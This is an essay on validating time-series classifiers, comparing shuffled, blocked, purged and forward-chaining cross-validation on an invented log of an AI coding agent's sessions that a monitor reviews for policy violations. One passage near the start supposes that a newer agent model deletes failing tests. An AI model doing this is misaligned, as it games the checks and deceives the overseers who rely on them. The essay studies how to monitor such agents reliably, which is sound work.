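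The tree also uses features such as failed commands, so it isn't purely autoregressive and the 2018 result doesn't cover it. According to Lusompa, outside features would do no harm under strict exogeneity, which requires the error on each record to average zero whatever the features are on every date, including later ones. The log could easily violate this. If the company restricts an account's permissions after a violation, more of its commands fail the following week, so those later features depend on the earlier verdict. The best reply is that ordinary cross-validation has support beyond the 2018 result. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) notes that existing large-sample results cover it for serially dependent data, but adds that they overlook how much the scores vary in finite samples. For this purpose, 240 violations is a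 small sample.

Replacing the agent on days 121 and 241 breaks stationarity. A defender of random cross-validation could shuffle only the current model's 4,000 sessions, but these contain just 80 violations, so much of the efficiency that made shuffling attractive would be lost. The defender could also transform the data, for instance by measuring failed commands relative to each model's average. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* considers k-fold valid again if such a transformation makes the series stationary. Rescaling can remove a shift in the average, but if only the second model deletes failing tests, rescaling the first model's sessions cannot produce an example of that behavior.

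The strongest reply in defense of random cross-validation is that forward-chaining on the old records can also badly understate future error if a new model replaces the current one in month 13 and behaves in ways no earlier model did.

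## The case for contiguous blocks with gaps

Contiguous blocks let the company test its rules on every violation without training on near-copies of it. The four versions of this method in use differ mainly in how many records they test at once and which neighbouring records they leave out of training.

### The four procedures

*Blocked folds* are the simplest version:

1. Put the records in date order and cut them into k stretches of equal length.
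2. Fit the rule on all stretches but one, and compute its loss on that one.
3. Repeat for every stretch and average the losses.

Contiguous blocks without gaps remove only the test block from the training data, but this already keeps the neighbours of most test records out of training. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) compared shuffled and contiguous folds on pure noise, where no model can predict anything. Five shuffled folds gave a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and outcomes, while five contiguous folds gave 0.004.

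Only records near the edges of a block still have close neighbours in the training data. Burman, Chow and Nolan dealt with these in 1994 by removing them. Their method, *h-block cross-validation*, tests one record at a time:

1. Hold out one record.
2. Remove the h records on each side of it.
3. Fit the rule on what remains and compute its loss on the held-out record.
4. Repeat for every record and average the losses.

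Counting h in days makes more sense for an audit log, because a fixed number of records covers less time in a busy week. With a gap of 21 days, the company tests sessions from day 200 on a rule learned from days 1 to 178 and 222 to 360, or about 10,570 sessions. All sessions from one day share a training set, so the company needs 360 fits instead of 12,000.

Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, found that h-block is unreliable for choosing between models. Even with unlimited data, it can keep picking a model with more detail than it needs. His alternative, *hv-block cross-validation*, enlarges the test set:

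1. Hold out record i together with the v records on each side, which makes 2v + 1 test records.
2. Remove a further h records on each side, or as many as exist near the ends of the series.
3. Fit the rule on what remains and compute its average loss Lᵢ on the test records.
4. Move i forward by one record and repeat.

The score is the average over all n − 2v positions at which the test set fits:

CV = (1/(n − 2v)) Σ Lᵢ, with i running from v + 1 to n − v

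Setting v to zero gives h-block. Racine claimed that for stationary data, the probability that hv-block picks the model that predicts best approaches 1 as the series grows. But Zheng (2019) showed in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* that his argument requires every record to appear in equally many test sets and every pair of records to appear together equally often, and hv-block doesn't meet these conditions. With ten records and v = 2, the first record appears in one test set and the middle ones in five. hv-block still did better in Racine's simulations with large samples, so it may work well, but Zheng considers its consistency an open question. He checked 64 later papers that cite Racine, and none had pointed out the mistake.

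The imbalance is awkward for a monitoring log because the newest sessions are probably the most like next month's. If each test set covers 61 days, day 180 appears in 61 test sets and day 360 in only one. Racine also requires the test set to become much larger than the training set. If the company tested on the last 240 days, a 21-day gap would leave 3,300 training sessions with about 66 violations. I therefore expect most companies to prefer separate blocks that test each session once.

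*Purging with an embargo* comes from finance, where an outcome often depends on prices over the following weeks, much as a verdict depends on later events. *Cross-Validation in Finance* argues that standard cross-validation fails on such data and even adds to overfitting when analysts use it to tune their models. The chapter belongs to the book in which Lopez de Prado (2018), in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, set out this procedure:

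1. Hold out one contiguous block.
2. Purge the training data of every record whose outcome window overlaps the outcome window of a test record.
3. Place an embargo on a further stretch after the block, where features may still reflect events from the test period.
4. Fit the rule, score it on the block, and repeat for every block.

In the invented log, purging removes 14 days on each side of the block. An embargo removes 7 more days after the block to cover the lookback window. The block needs no embargo before it, because a real monitor would also have had those earlier sessions and their final verdicts. Holding out an inner two-month block then leaves 265 days for training, or about 8,830 sessions.

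### How long the gap should be

The two windows determine the minimum gap. A session on day t draws on days t − 7 to t + 14, so two sessions share no days if they are more than 21 days apart. Suppose the company uses six two-month blocks and tests on months 3 and 4, which are days 61 to 120. The last test session, on day 120, draws on days 113 to 134. A session on day 141 also draws on day 134, but the window for a session on day 142 starts on day 135. Strict separation therefore requires removing days 40 to 60 and days 121 to 141 from the training data.

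| Test block | Days removed | Days left for training | Training sessions | Violations among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner, no gap | 0 | 300 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Inner, 21 days each side | 42 | 258 | 8,600 | 172 |
| First or last, 21 days on one side | 21 | 279 | 9,300 | 186 |

When an inner block is the test set, the gap removes 14% of the training data. With blocking alone, 42 of the block's 60 days would share at least one day of events with a training session.

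Longer windows require longer gaps, which leave less data for training. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) needs to remove only five days on each side to allow for its lookback windows. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) requires a gap longer than the whole span of information that one training label can draw on. Its longest forecast horizon is 20 days, but its gaps are 140 market dates, longer than its test blocks. If the company computed features over 90 days instead of 7, the gap would grow to 104 days, and a test block in the middle of the year would leave only about 3,070 training sessions.

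Records can also resemble each other even when their windows don't overlap, for instance if a team works on the same project all summer. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (Otto, Fassò and Maranzano, 2024) lists three ways to find a sufficient distance between training and test records. The analyst can measure how far correlation extends in either the raw data or the model's residuals, or test for the shortest distance at which training and test records are uncorrelated.

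If the residuals had the same correlation as the earlier daily series, 0.9ʰ at a distance of h days, it would fall below 0.10 at 22 days and below 0.05 at 29. By the covariance formula, a correlation of at most 0.05 with every training record lowers the error of an averaging rule by at most 0.10 times the noise variance. Lengthening the gap from 21 to 28 days would keep the correlation within that limit but exclude another 467 sessions for an inner block.

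Residuals can make the necessary gap look shorter than it is. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, explain that a flexible model can absorb part of the dependence through features that vary with it. The residuals then look independent, although the model has only learned the structure of its own training data. They therefore treat the range of residual correlation as a minimum, check the raw data too, and recommend blocking even when the residuals show no correlation. This conflicts with the advice to trust shuffling once a Ljung-Box test has passed. Their argument is the better one for the invented log, where that test would barely detect Team 14's faulty script. The company should base the gap on the windows and use the residuals only as a reason to lengthen it.

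### How long the blocks should be

With a fixed gap, shorter blocks leave more data for training. They also keep every test session close to the training data, which may make the task easier than it will be in practice.

| Length of test block | Training sessions, inner block | Violations per block | Distance to nearest training session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 10,567 | Fewer than 1 | 22 days |
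| 30 days | 9,600 | 20 | 22 to 36 days |
| 60 days | 8,600 | 40 | 22 to 51 days |
| 120 days | 6,600 | 80 | 22 to 81 days |

Suppose the company refits its tree every month. Since its newest final verdict is always 14 days old, the tree will classify sessions 15 to 44 days after the newest session in its training data. Blocks of 60 days come closest to matching that range. Blocks of 30 days are too short, even though each tree is used for a month, because an inner block has training data on both sides, so its sessions are never more than half a block (plus the gap) from the nearest training session.

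### Accounts and incidents

Even with a gap in time, the same account can appear in both the training and test data. If Team 14 works all year, a model tested on months 7 and 8 is still trained on the team's sessions from other months. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) split two datasets by date and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgages had records on both sides. He then compared models trained with and without other records of the tested drives and mortgages, keeping the amount of training data the same. Including those records raised AUROC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. A long gap reduced these gains to 0.019 and 0.032.

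Hendel labelled every record of a failing drive as a failure, so identifying the drive is enough to predict the label. Team 14 breaks policy in only a few of its sessions, so the effect should be smaller in the log.

Whether to hold out whole accounts depends on where the rule will be used. A rule for existing teams can be learned from their earlier sessions, but new customers have no earlier sessions to learn from. Roberts and colleagues give an example with 43 elk tracked by satellite. Their model of where elk prefer to be scored extremely well when every animal contributed positions to every fold. When whole animals were held out, it did notably worse and its scores varied much more. Holding out animals whose ranges didn't overlap made no further difference, which suggests that the individual animal was the right unit to hold out.

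The company can divide the accounts into five groups and hold out one group and one block together. It then tests on that group's sessions in that block and trains on the other four groups' sessions outside the block and its gaps. Deleting every account that appears in the test block from the training data would leave nothing to train on if all teams use the agent every month. Otto and colleagues describe the same design for measuring stations, with places and periods held out at once. The design takes 30 fits on this log. When an inner block is held out, the training set has about 6,880 sessions with 138 violations. Each test set has about 400 sessions with 8 violations.

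Incidents need separate treatment because two teams may use the same faulty script. The 21-day gap prevents an incident of up to three weeks from appearing in both the training and test data. But if the script stayed in use from day 200 to day 270, a rule tested on months 7 and 8 would be trained on the last nine days of the incident. Each incident should therefore have an identifier, so that all its sessions can be dropped from training if any of them falls in the test block. This is slightly too strict for very long incidents, because the first verdicts would be final before the incident ended.

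### Evidence from ecology

Ecologists have the same problem with neighbouring places as the company has with neighbouring days. Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, where a species' abundance depended on four environmental variables. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each landscape and measured its true error on the other 99. Random folds underestimated this error, while blocked folds and a spatial version of h-block came much closer to it. Without a gap, the blocks had to be substantially larger than the range of residual correlation, which was about 10 cells. For the h-block version, a gap as wide as that range was enough.

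Another of their simulations tested how well different methods choose a model. It used 50 invented species, with similar traits in closely related species, and eight regressions of increasing complexity, one of them correct. Random folds and other methods that ignored the relatedness chose the correct regression in 12% to 18% of 100 runs, and more often chose one too complex. Blocked folds did well, but a regression that modelled the relatedness directly did best, with 60%. Blocked cross-validation with five folds also overestimated the error.

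Roberts and colleagues warn about this last result in general terms. Holding out a block can remove a whole range of conditions from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. In their study of Douglas fir in western North America, residual correlation had practically vanished beyond 220 km, but accuracy kept falling at much greater distances between training and test sites. They doubt that new climates explain much of the fall, and think differences in competition, disease or local adaptation between distant regions are a more likely cause.

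An audit log can have the same problem. Suppose customers run large code migrations only in months 11 and 12. If those months are held out for testing, the training data contains no migrations, but the tree that the company deploys next year will be trained on two months of them. The blocked score then overstates the error for the next migration season. Roberts and colleagues suggest spreading small blocks across folds so that each fold covers varied conditions. The company could test months 2 and 8 together, for example, but the additional gaps would reduce the training data from 8,600 sessions to 7,200.

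They consider a slightly pessimistic estimate much less harmful than unwarranted confidence. That is reasonable when a company is deciding whether to rely on a rule at all, but less convincing when it is choosing between rules, because forced extrapolation may lower one tree's score more than another's and so change which ranks first.

These simulations are good evidence against random folds when neighbouring records are alike. But none of them models time, and the "new" landscapes came from the same simulated process as the old ones, so they can't show whether it is safe to train on records later than the test records when the log drifts.

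### Training on the future

When the company tests on months 1 and 2, all the training records come from later months, so no real monitor could have used the learned rule during those two months. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* acknowledges this as a disadvantage of purged cross-validation.

Defenders answer that in a stationary process, later records only cause trouble if they carry information about the test records themselves. Li makes this precise. Let M be the largest possible loss, and let β(d) measure how strongly events up to one date depend on events at least d days later, with zero meaning independence. If the nearest later training record is d days away, the later records bias the expected loss on a test record by at most

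2M β(d)

The formula depends on the distance of the later records, not their number, which is why a gap helps. However, the bound is of little use for estimating the actual size of the bias. With a penalty of 1 for a missed violation, guaranteeing a bias of less than 0.001 per session would require β to be below 0.0005, and nobody could establish that from a year of records.

Reading the score as an estimate of future error requires stationarity, even though Li's bound doesn't. A gap can stop a training record from revealing a test record's verdict, but the sessions of month 3 may still differ from those of month 13. Otto and colleagues likewise warn that blocked schemes can be strongly misleading for non-stationary series, because the future may differ from the training data, the test data or both.

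Blocked cross-validation also tests every period. Lopez de Prado distinguishes between using past data to replay history and using it to simulate scenarios that did not happen. A blocked test on months 3 and 4 does the second, because it estimates how well a rule learned from the rest of the year would have worked in those two months. Li proves that any scheme that tests every record and trains on most of the log each time must sometimes train on records from after the test period. Differences between blocks may be due to chance, though. With 40 violations in each block, the measured catch rate for a tree that catches 75% of violations in the long run has a margin of error of about 13 points in any one block.

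Contiguous blocks with gaps do not fully account for the replacement of the agent on day 121. When the company tests on months 5 and 6, the training data include 1,300 of the second model's sessions from days 202 to 240, with about 26 violations. As with shuffled folds, the tree can learn from violations that a real monitor would not yet have seen. So the blocked score is too optimistic about the weeks after a replacement, and only holding out the whole system version would correct this bias.

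The defenders' case is stronger for month 13, provided the company keeps the third model. The deployed tree will have learned from nearly four months of that model's sessions. A test on months 9 and 10 is closer to those conditions if the training data includes part of months 11 and 12 than if it includes only sessions from the two older models.

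## The case for training only on the past

Blocked folds let a tree learn from a new model's violations before any would have been available to a real monitor. Forward-chaining validation avoids this by training only on records from before each cut-off. The score then measures how well the company would have done last year if it had followed the same procedure. The company needs to assume stationarity, or something similar, only when it uses last year's score to predict next year's.

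### Ways of moving the cut-off

The simplest version is a single final holdout. The company fits a tree on the first ten months and tests it once, on months 11 and 12. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that this method suits forecasting competitions, where the organisers never disclose the test data. But the score depends entirely on one period, which here contains only 40 violations. If customers happen to run unusual jobs in those months, the score reflects those jobs.

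Moving the cut-off forward gives several test periods. After each test, the tested records join the training data and the company fits a new rule. The company can keep all the older records (a growing window), which suits short logs, or drop the oldest as it adds new ones (a sliding window), which suits logs whose old records no longer resemble new ones. It can also let the window grow until it holds enough records and then keep its length fixed.

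Repeated holdout uses random cut-offs. The company might draw 20 of them between day 120 and day 300, test each rule on the 60 days after each cut-off, and average the scores. The average depends less on any one choice of dates, but the test periods overlap, so 20 cut-offs give much less information than 20 tests on separate periods would. Random cut-offs also test the newest sessions less often. Of the 181 possible cut-offs, 60 include day 240 in the test period, but only one includes day 360.

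In *test-then-train* or *prequential* evaluation, each record is used first for testing and then for training. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) traces the idea to work by Dawid in 1984. Analysts often give recent results more weight, for example by multiplying the weight of all older records by a factor α whenever a new one arrives. With α = 0.999, the memory is 1/(1 − α) = 1,000 sessions, or one month of the invented log. The effective sample size is (1 + α)/(1 − α), or about 2,000 sessions with 40 violations, so the running score is about as precise as a single two-month test.

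The textbook version assumes that each verdict arrives immediately. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) instead keeps records in a queue until their verdicts arrive. The program scores each record using the prediction it made when the record came in, and only then trains on it. Scoring the original prediction is right for a monitor, because recognising a violation a week later doesn't stop it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes a version called interleaved chunks, which stores records in batches until their labels are available, then tests and retrains on each batch.

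### Labels that came later

Putting records in date order may remove very little of the bias if the training verdicts were not yet available at the training date. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 1.1 million programs that people submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. The researchers retrained a detector every week and compared three ways of measuring how much malware it caught when it raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless programs.

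| Measurement | Malware caught |
| --- | --- |
| Random cross-validation | About 92% |
| Train on earlier programs, with labels from later scans | 91% |
| Train on earlier programs, with labels known at the time | 72% |

Date order alone therefore removed only about one of the 20 points of inflation. Scanners often miss new malware at first, and the detector learned from the later labels which programs the scanners had missed.

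The delay in this experiment was much longer than 14 days, since the final labels came from scans at least eight months after a program first appeared. Miller and colleagues also tried shorter delays, this time allowing false alarms on 1% of harmless programs. Detection was 76% with the labels known at the time, 80% when they released the final labels after four weeks, and 84% when they released them after one week. Both methods that ignored label dates gave 92%. The gap may be smaller for audit records, because malware authors try to evade scanners, but even a short delay can affect the measured detection rate.

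### An algorithm that replays the year

To avoid these errors, the company can repeat last year's decisions in order, using only what it knew on each date:

1. List the dates on which it would have refitted the rule, and set T to the earliest.
2. Select the sessions whose verdicts were final by T, and use each verdict as it stood on T.
3. Compute each session's features from data that was available when the session took place. Fit any scaler on the selected sessions alone.
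4. Choose the rule's settings and alert threshold, and fit the rule, using only these sessions.
5. Apply the rule to every session from T until the next refit, and store its flags.
6. Move T to the next date and return to step 2.
7. After the last period, score the stored flags against the latest verdicts, for each period and overall.

Step 3 depends on when data becomes available as well as when events happen. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* gives the example of a model that uses whole-day summaries and so can't run until midnight. Likewise, if the company counts failed commands overnight, the rule can't use today's count for a session at 10 a.m. The replay should also include delays in installing a rule. If staff take a week to approve each new tree, the replay should apply the old tree to that week's sessions.

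Step 7 needs verdicts on sessions that nobody flagged. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that when data is partly labelled, analysts can compute the loss only where labels exist. If reviewers judged only the sessions that last year's rule flagged, the replay can't count the violations that rule missed. Prati and de Faria estimate missing labels from a model's predicted probabilities. For delayed labels, their method recovered the share of cases caught in some real settings but only partly corrected other measures. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions would be more reliable and would also improve the other ways of splitting the log.

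### The replay on the invented log

Suppose the first fit uses months 1 to 4 and the tests are two-month blocks from month 5 onwards. Because verdicts take 14 days, each training set ends 14 days before its cut-off.

| Cut-off | Training days | Training records | Violations among them | Records from the tested model | Test months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 120 | 1 to 106 | 3,533 | 71 | 0 | 5 and 6 |
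| Day 180 | 1 to 166 | 5,533 | 111 | 1,533 | 7 and 8 |
| Day 240 | 1 to 226 | 7,533 | 151 | 0 | 9 and 10 |
| Day 300 | 1 to 286 | 9,533 | 191 | 1,533 | 11 and 12 |

The four tests cover 8,000 sessions and 160 violations. For a tree that catches 75% of violations, the margin of error across all four tests is about 7 points. If the company refits every month, the replay should too. That requires eight fits, with training sets that grow from 3,533 to 10,533 records, but the test sessions are the same 8,000.

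A gap of 14 days is enough here, although blocked folds need 21. The last training session before the first cut-off was on day 106, and its verdict depends on events up to day 120. The first test session is on day 121, and its features cover days 114 to 120, so the two sessions share seven days of events. But a real monitor on day 121 would have had both the final verdict from day 106 and the previous week's events, so the tree may legitimately benefit from the overlap.

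The overlap also doesn't make the score too optimistic, because the deployed tree will have the same advantage. The bias is therefore zero by Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition, as long as the process is stationary. A 21-day gap would remove another 233 sessions from each training set and test a tree trained on older data than the company would have. Blocked folds need the longer gap because their training sets also include sessions from after the test block.

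The company can't safely shorten the 14-day wait by using early verdicts. Reviewers may confirm some violations within a day, but they can't clear a session as harmless until the 14 days are over. If the company added its confirmed violations from days 107 to 120 to the training data, every record from those two weeks would be a violation. The tree could then learn to flag any session that looks recent.

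### TESSERACT

The classic demonstration of what happens when training data must predate test data uses Android malware. For *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded the rest. About 10% of the apps in the dataset were malware, roughly the share they estimated for Android as a whole.

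They required a realistic test to meet three constraints:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in real use.

They re-evaluated two published detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how an app calls Android's functions. They scored both with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags).

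| Test, with 10% malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Detecting past malware | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Past malware is easier to detect because the training data probably contains a later variant of the same family. A good score on past malware is useful to someone searching old records, but it is weak evidence that the detector will catch new malware. When the malware and the harmless apps come from different dates, a detector can separate them by age, for instance by checking for functions that Android introduced recently. The company that deleted its old harmless sessions would have the same problem.

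The class balance can hide a detector's decline even when the training data predates the test data. With 90% malware in both sets, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. But flagging every app as malware would score 0.95 at that share, and only 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malware.

To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues compute the score for each month separately and take the area under the resulting curve:

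AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

Here fₖ is the score in test period k and N is the number of periods. The result is close to a plain average, except that the first and last periods get half the weight of the others. This hardly matters over 24 months. With the invented log's four blocks, though, months 11 and 12 would count for one sixth of the total instead of one quarter, even though they are probably the most like month 13, so a plain average would suit the company better.

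Shuffling accounts for only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58. Cross-validation trained the detectors on apps from all three years, while the time-ordered test trained them only on apps from 2014 and left them unchanged for two years. When the researchers retrained monthly on all the apps so far, the AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82 for DREBIN and from 0.32 to 0.68 for MaMaDroid, which closed about 70% of each detector's gap to cross-validation. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps that DREBIN classified with the least confidence, 709 in all, raised its AUT to 0.71. A company that retrains regularly can therefore expect a much smaller fall than one that leaves its detector unchanged.

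The retrained scores may still be too high. The first constraint covers the dates of the apps but not of their labels, and Pendlebury and colleagues used labels that had had time to settle. Such labels caused nearly all the inflation in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and compared DREBIN with a neural network that uses the same features. Cross-validation gave F1 scores of 0.85 for DREBIN and 0.84 for the network. When trained on 2014 alone, they had AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49 over the next four years. Monthly retraining raised these to 0.79 and 0.82, so the network's cross-validated score was only about 0.02 too high for someone who retrains every month and gets labels immediately.

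The extension also changed two of the earlier findings. Mismatched dates no longer inflated DREBIN's score, which was 0.30 with mismatched dates and 0.47 with matched ones. Learning to recognise dates can evidently lower a detector's score as well as raise it, depending on the dates in the test data. The original study had also found that a neural network stayed accurate longer than the other detectors. In the new data this held for the first two years, but over four years the network did no better than DREBIN.

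Kan and colleagues found much less decline outside Android. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months after training on three months of data, and one for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. They caution that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear. How much a time-ordered test lowers the score therefore depends on how fast the records change, and the company can't learn from the malware figures how fast its own log changes.

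### Costs and replies

One drawback is that the early training sets are small. The first tree in the replay learns from 71 violations, while the tree that the company fits at the end of day 360 will learn from about 231. Starting the tests at day 180 raises the smallest training set to 111 violations but leaves only 120 for testing. A sliding window avoids this difference in training set size if the company also intends to deploy a tree fitted on a window of that length. With a 106-day window, every tree, including the deployed one, learns from 3,533 sessions. At day 300, 43% of that window comes from the third model, compared with 16% of the growing window. But every tree then learns from only about 71 violations.

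The replay also has only four test periods, and it never tests on the 80 violations in months 1 to 4. Shorter periods would give more tests but make each score less reliable. Pendlebury and colleagues use at least 1,000 apps per period as a rule of thumb. Each month of the invented log has at least that many sessions, but 1,000 sessions contain only 20 violations, while 1,000 of their apps contain about 100 examples of malware. Defenders can reply that the untested months are the oldest and probably the least like month 13, and that separate scores for each period show how much performance varies over time, which a single pooled score does not.

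The average score tends to be pessimistic because the early trees are trained on little data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* reports that prequential evaluation with a growing window is known to overestimate error, and cites an empirical comparison in which a sliding window worked best. The pessimism can distort a choice between trees, because a detailed tree usually needs more data than a simple one, so the small early training sets hurt its score more. The company could compare the trees on just the last two blocks, but these contain only 80 violations.

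The results also depend on the cut-offs. In Kan and colleagues' yearly scores, DREBIN beat the neural network in the first, third and fourth test years but lost in the second, so someone who tested only on the second year would have chosen the network. In the invented log, the agent is replaced at days 120 and 240, which are also cut-offs, so half of the tests apply the tree to a model that is absent from its training data. If the first cut-off were 30 days later, its training set would include 533 sessions from the second model, with about 11 violations.

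Defenders recommend averaging over several schedules or using random cut-offs, although neither adds any violations to the log. The company should choose the schedule before it sees any scores, so that it can't pick the one that makes the rule look best. If it already refits its rule on fixed dates, it should use those dates as the cut-offs. Any weakness that then appears in the replay just after a replacement is one the company would really have had.

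## Which split best predicts error on later records

Each way of splitting a log assumes something about how its records relate to each other and to their dates. Researchers can test these assumptions if they have enough past records to set aside the newest ones as a stand-in for future records.

### Judging estimates by a later period

The test has four steps:

1. Cut the dated records into an early part and a later part.
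2. Use each splitting method on the early part alone to estimate the rule's error.
3. Fit the rule to the whole early part and measure its actual error on the later part.
4. Subtract the actual error from each estimate.

A negative difference means the estimate was too optimistic. The size of the differences matters as well as their average, because a method whose estimates are 5 points too high on half the datasets and 5 points too low on the rest has an average difference of zero.

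Many comparisons of shuffled folds and time-ordered tests don't check either score against the error on later records. If the shuffled folds give a better score, we know that the two methods disagree, but not which is closer to that error.

In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) ran the full test on 1.44 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled negative, neutral or positive. In each language, the early part was first the oldest 10,000 tweets, then the oldest 20,000, and so on. The later part was always the next 10,000 tweets, or whatever remained at the end. This gave 138 pairs of early and later data. The researchers used support vector machines that separate classes with flat boundaries throughout, and compared six ways of estimating their performance.

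Cerqueira and colleagues applied the 11 methods from their re-run of Bergmeir's simulation to 62 real series, again treating the last 30% of each series as the later part. The series had between 949 and 3,000 values each and included water consumption in Porto, river flows, stock prices and a hospital's energy use. The model had to predict the next value.

### Errors in opposite directions

Mozetič and colleagues scored the classifier with Krippendorff's Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also used an F1 score averaged over the negative and positive classes. A positive number in this table means the estimate was too high.

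| Method, on the early tweets | Median difference, Alpha | Median difference, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten random folds | +0.046 | +0.030 |
| Ten blocked folds | +0.013 | +0.016 |
| Ten blocked folds with balanced classes | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Past to future, 20 samples, 9:1 | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Past to future, 10 samples, 9:1 | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| Past to future, 10 samples, 2:1 | −0.031 | −0.013 |

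The ratios compare the amounts of training and test data. Most of the actual Alpha scores were between 0.2 and 0.55, so estimates from random folds were typically too high by about a tenth of the score.

Blocked folds came closer than random folds to the results on later records for both Alpha and F1, a difference significant at the 1% level. The best blocked method and the best past-to-future method did not differ significantly. A second test, which ranked all six methods together, separated only the two best methods from random folds on Alpha, and none on F1.

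Both tests counted each language as one dataset, which is right because the early parts within a language overlap and Spanish alone supplies 23 of the 138 pairs. But with only 13 independent results, finding no significant difference between blocked folds and past-to-future tests is weak evidence that they are equally good.

Cerqueira and colleagues also found that cross-validation tended to underestimate the model's error on later values and that past-to-future methods tended to overestimate it. We would expect cross-validation to underestimate error if information leaks from neighbouring or later records. The overestimates probably come partly from smaller training sets. In the tweet study, each past-to-future sample covered only part of the early data, while every cross-validation fold trained on 90% of it. The classifier also tended to improve with more data. In English, its actual Alpha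 rose from 0.41 after training on 10,000 tweets to 0.53 after 80,000.

A company could therefore run both kinds of validation and hope that the future error lies between the two estimates. This often works, but for the English and Portuguese tweets, the median estimate from all six methods was too low on both measures. The Portuguese tweets changed topic radically, and the actual Alpha fell from 0.43 to 0.18 during the change before recovering to 0.47. Random folds had the smallest median difference for Portuguese, probably because they usually overestimate performance, which offset some of the shortfall. No way of splitting the early data can show whether the later data will be easier or harder.

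### Stationary and drifting series

Cerqueira and colleagues used a statistical test to classify their series, 31 as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. The test checks for changes over time in how strongly a series varies at different time scales.

On the stationary series, random folds had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, random folds were among the worst methods, and single and repeated holdout were the best. Across all 62 series, repeated holdout ranked first, and blocked folds were the best form of cross-validation. These results are for a rule-based regression model, but a random forest and a penalised linear regression led to similar conclusions.

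This is the most direct evidence that drift determines whether shuffling is safe, and it fits both Bergmeir's result for stationary series and the objections to shuffling a live log. However, the 62 series come from far fewer independent sources. Nine of the 31 stationary series are aerospace companies' share prices, which the researchers converted to daily changes. These changes are nearly unpredictable, so any method has little room to misestimate the error. Ten of the 31 non-stationary series come from one set of air-quality measurements in an Italian city.

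The result also supports only some kinds of past-to-future testing. Repeated holdout trained every model on 60% of the early part and tested it on the next 10%, so all of its tests fell in the last 40%. The version with growing blocks started with only a tenth of the data, and it did not give the best error estimates on the drifting series. The replay of the invented log resembles that version because its early trees also have little training data. A company could match repeated holdout more closely by starting the replay around day 216, 60% of the way through the year, but it would then test fewer violations.

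### Date order or smaller training sets

Small early training sets can lower a forward-chaining score even if the order of the records makes no difference. Roth separated the effect of training size from the effect of order with a *size-matched control*, which uses the same training and test sizes as the forward-chaining test but puts the records in random order.

To match the replay's first cut-off, the company would pick 3,533 sessions at random for training and another 2,000 for testing. It would do the same with 5,533, 7,533 and 9,533 training sessions for the other cut-offs. Suppose the tree then catches 82% of violations with ten random folds, 77% in this size-matched control and 70% in the replay. Smaller training sets would account for 5 of the 12 points between the random folds and the replay, and the order of the records for the other 7.

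Roth searched 1,853 public datasets for columns that appeared to contain dates or times, and found 129. Only 14 of these, all outside finance, had genuine timestamps. Another 23 had misleading column names, such as hours worked per week. The remaining 92 held currency prices, which served as a check on the method because past prices should be almost no help in predicting later ones.

| Datasets | Number | Size-matched AUROC minus forward-chaining AUROC | Share above zero |
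| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine dates | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Misleading column names | 23 | +0.002 | Not reported |

The currency result is reassuring, because a method that found a large effect there would be suspect. The result for genuine dates is much less secure. The 57% share means 8 of the 14 datasets had a positive difference, and a fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 14 throws about 40% of the time. Roth gives no confidence interval for the average of 0.023. One dataset on credit card fraud had a difference of 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 records but 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. If the average includes the larger figure, that dataset accounts for more than a third of the average.

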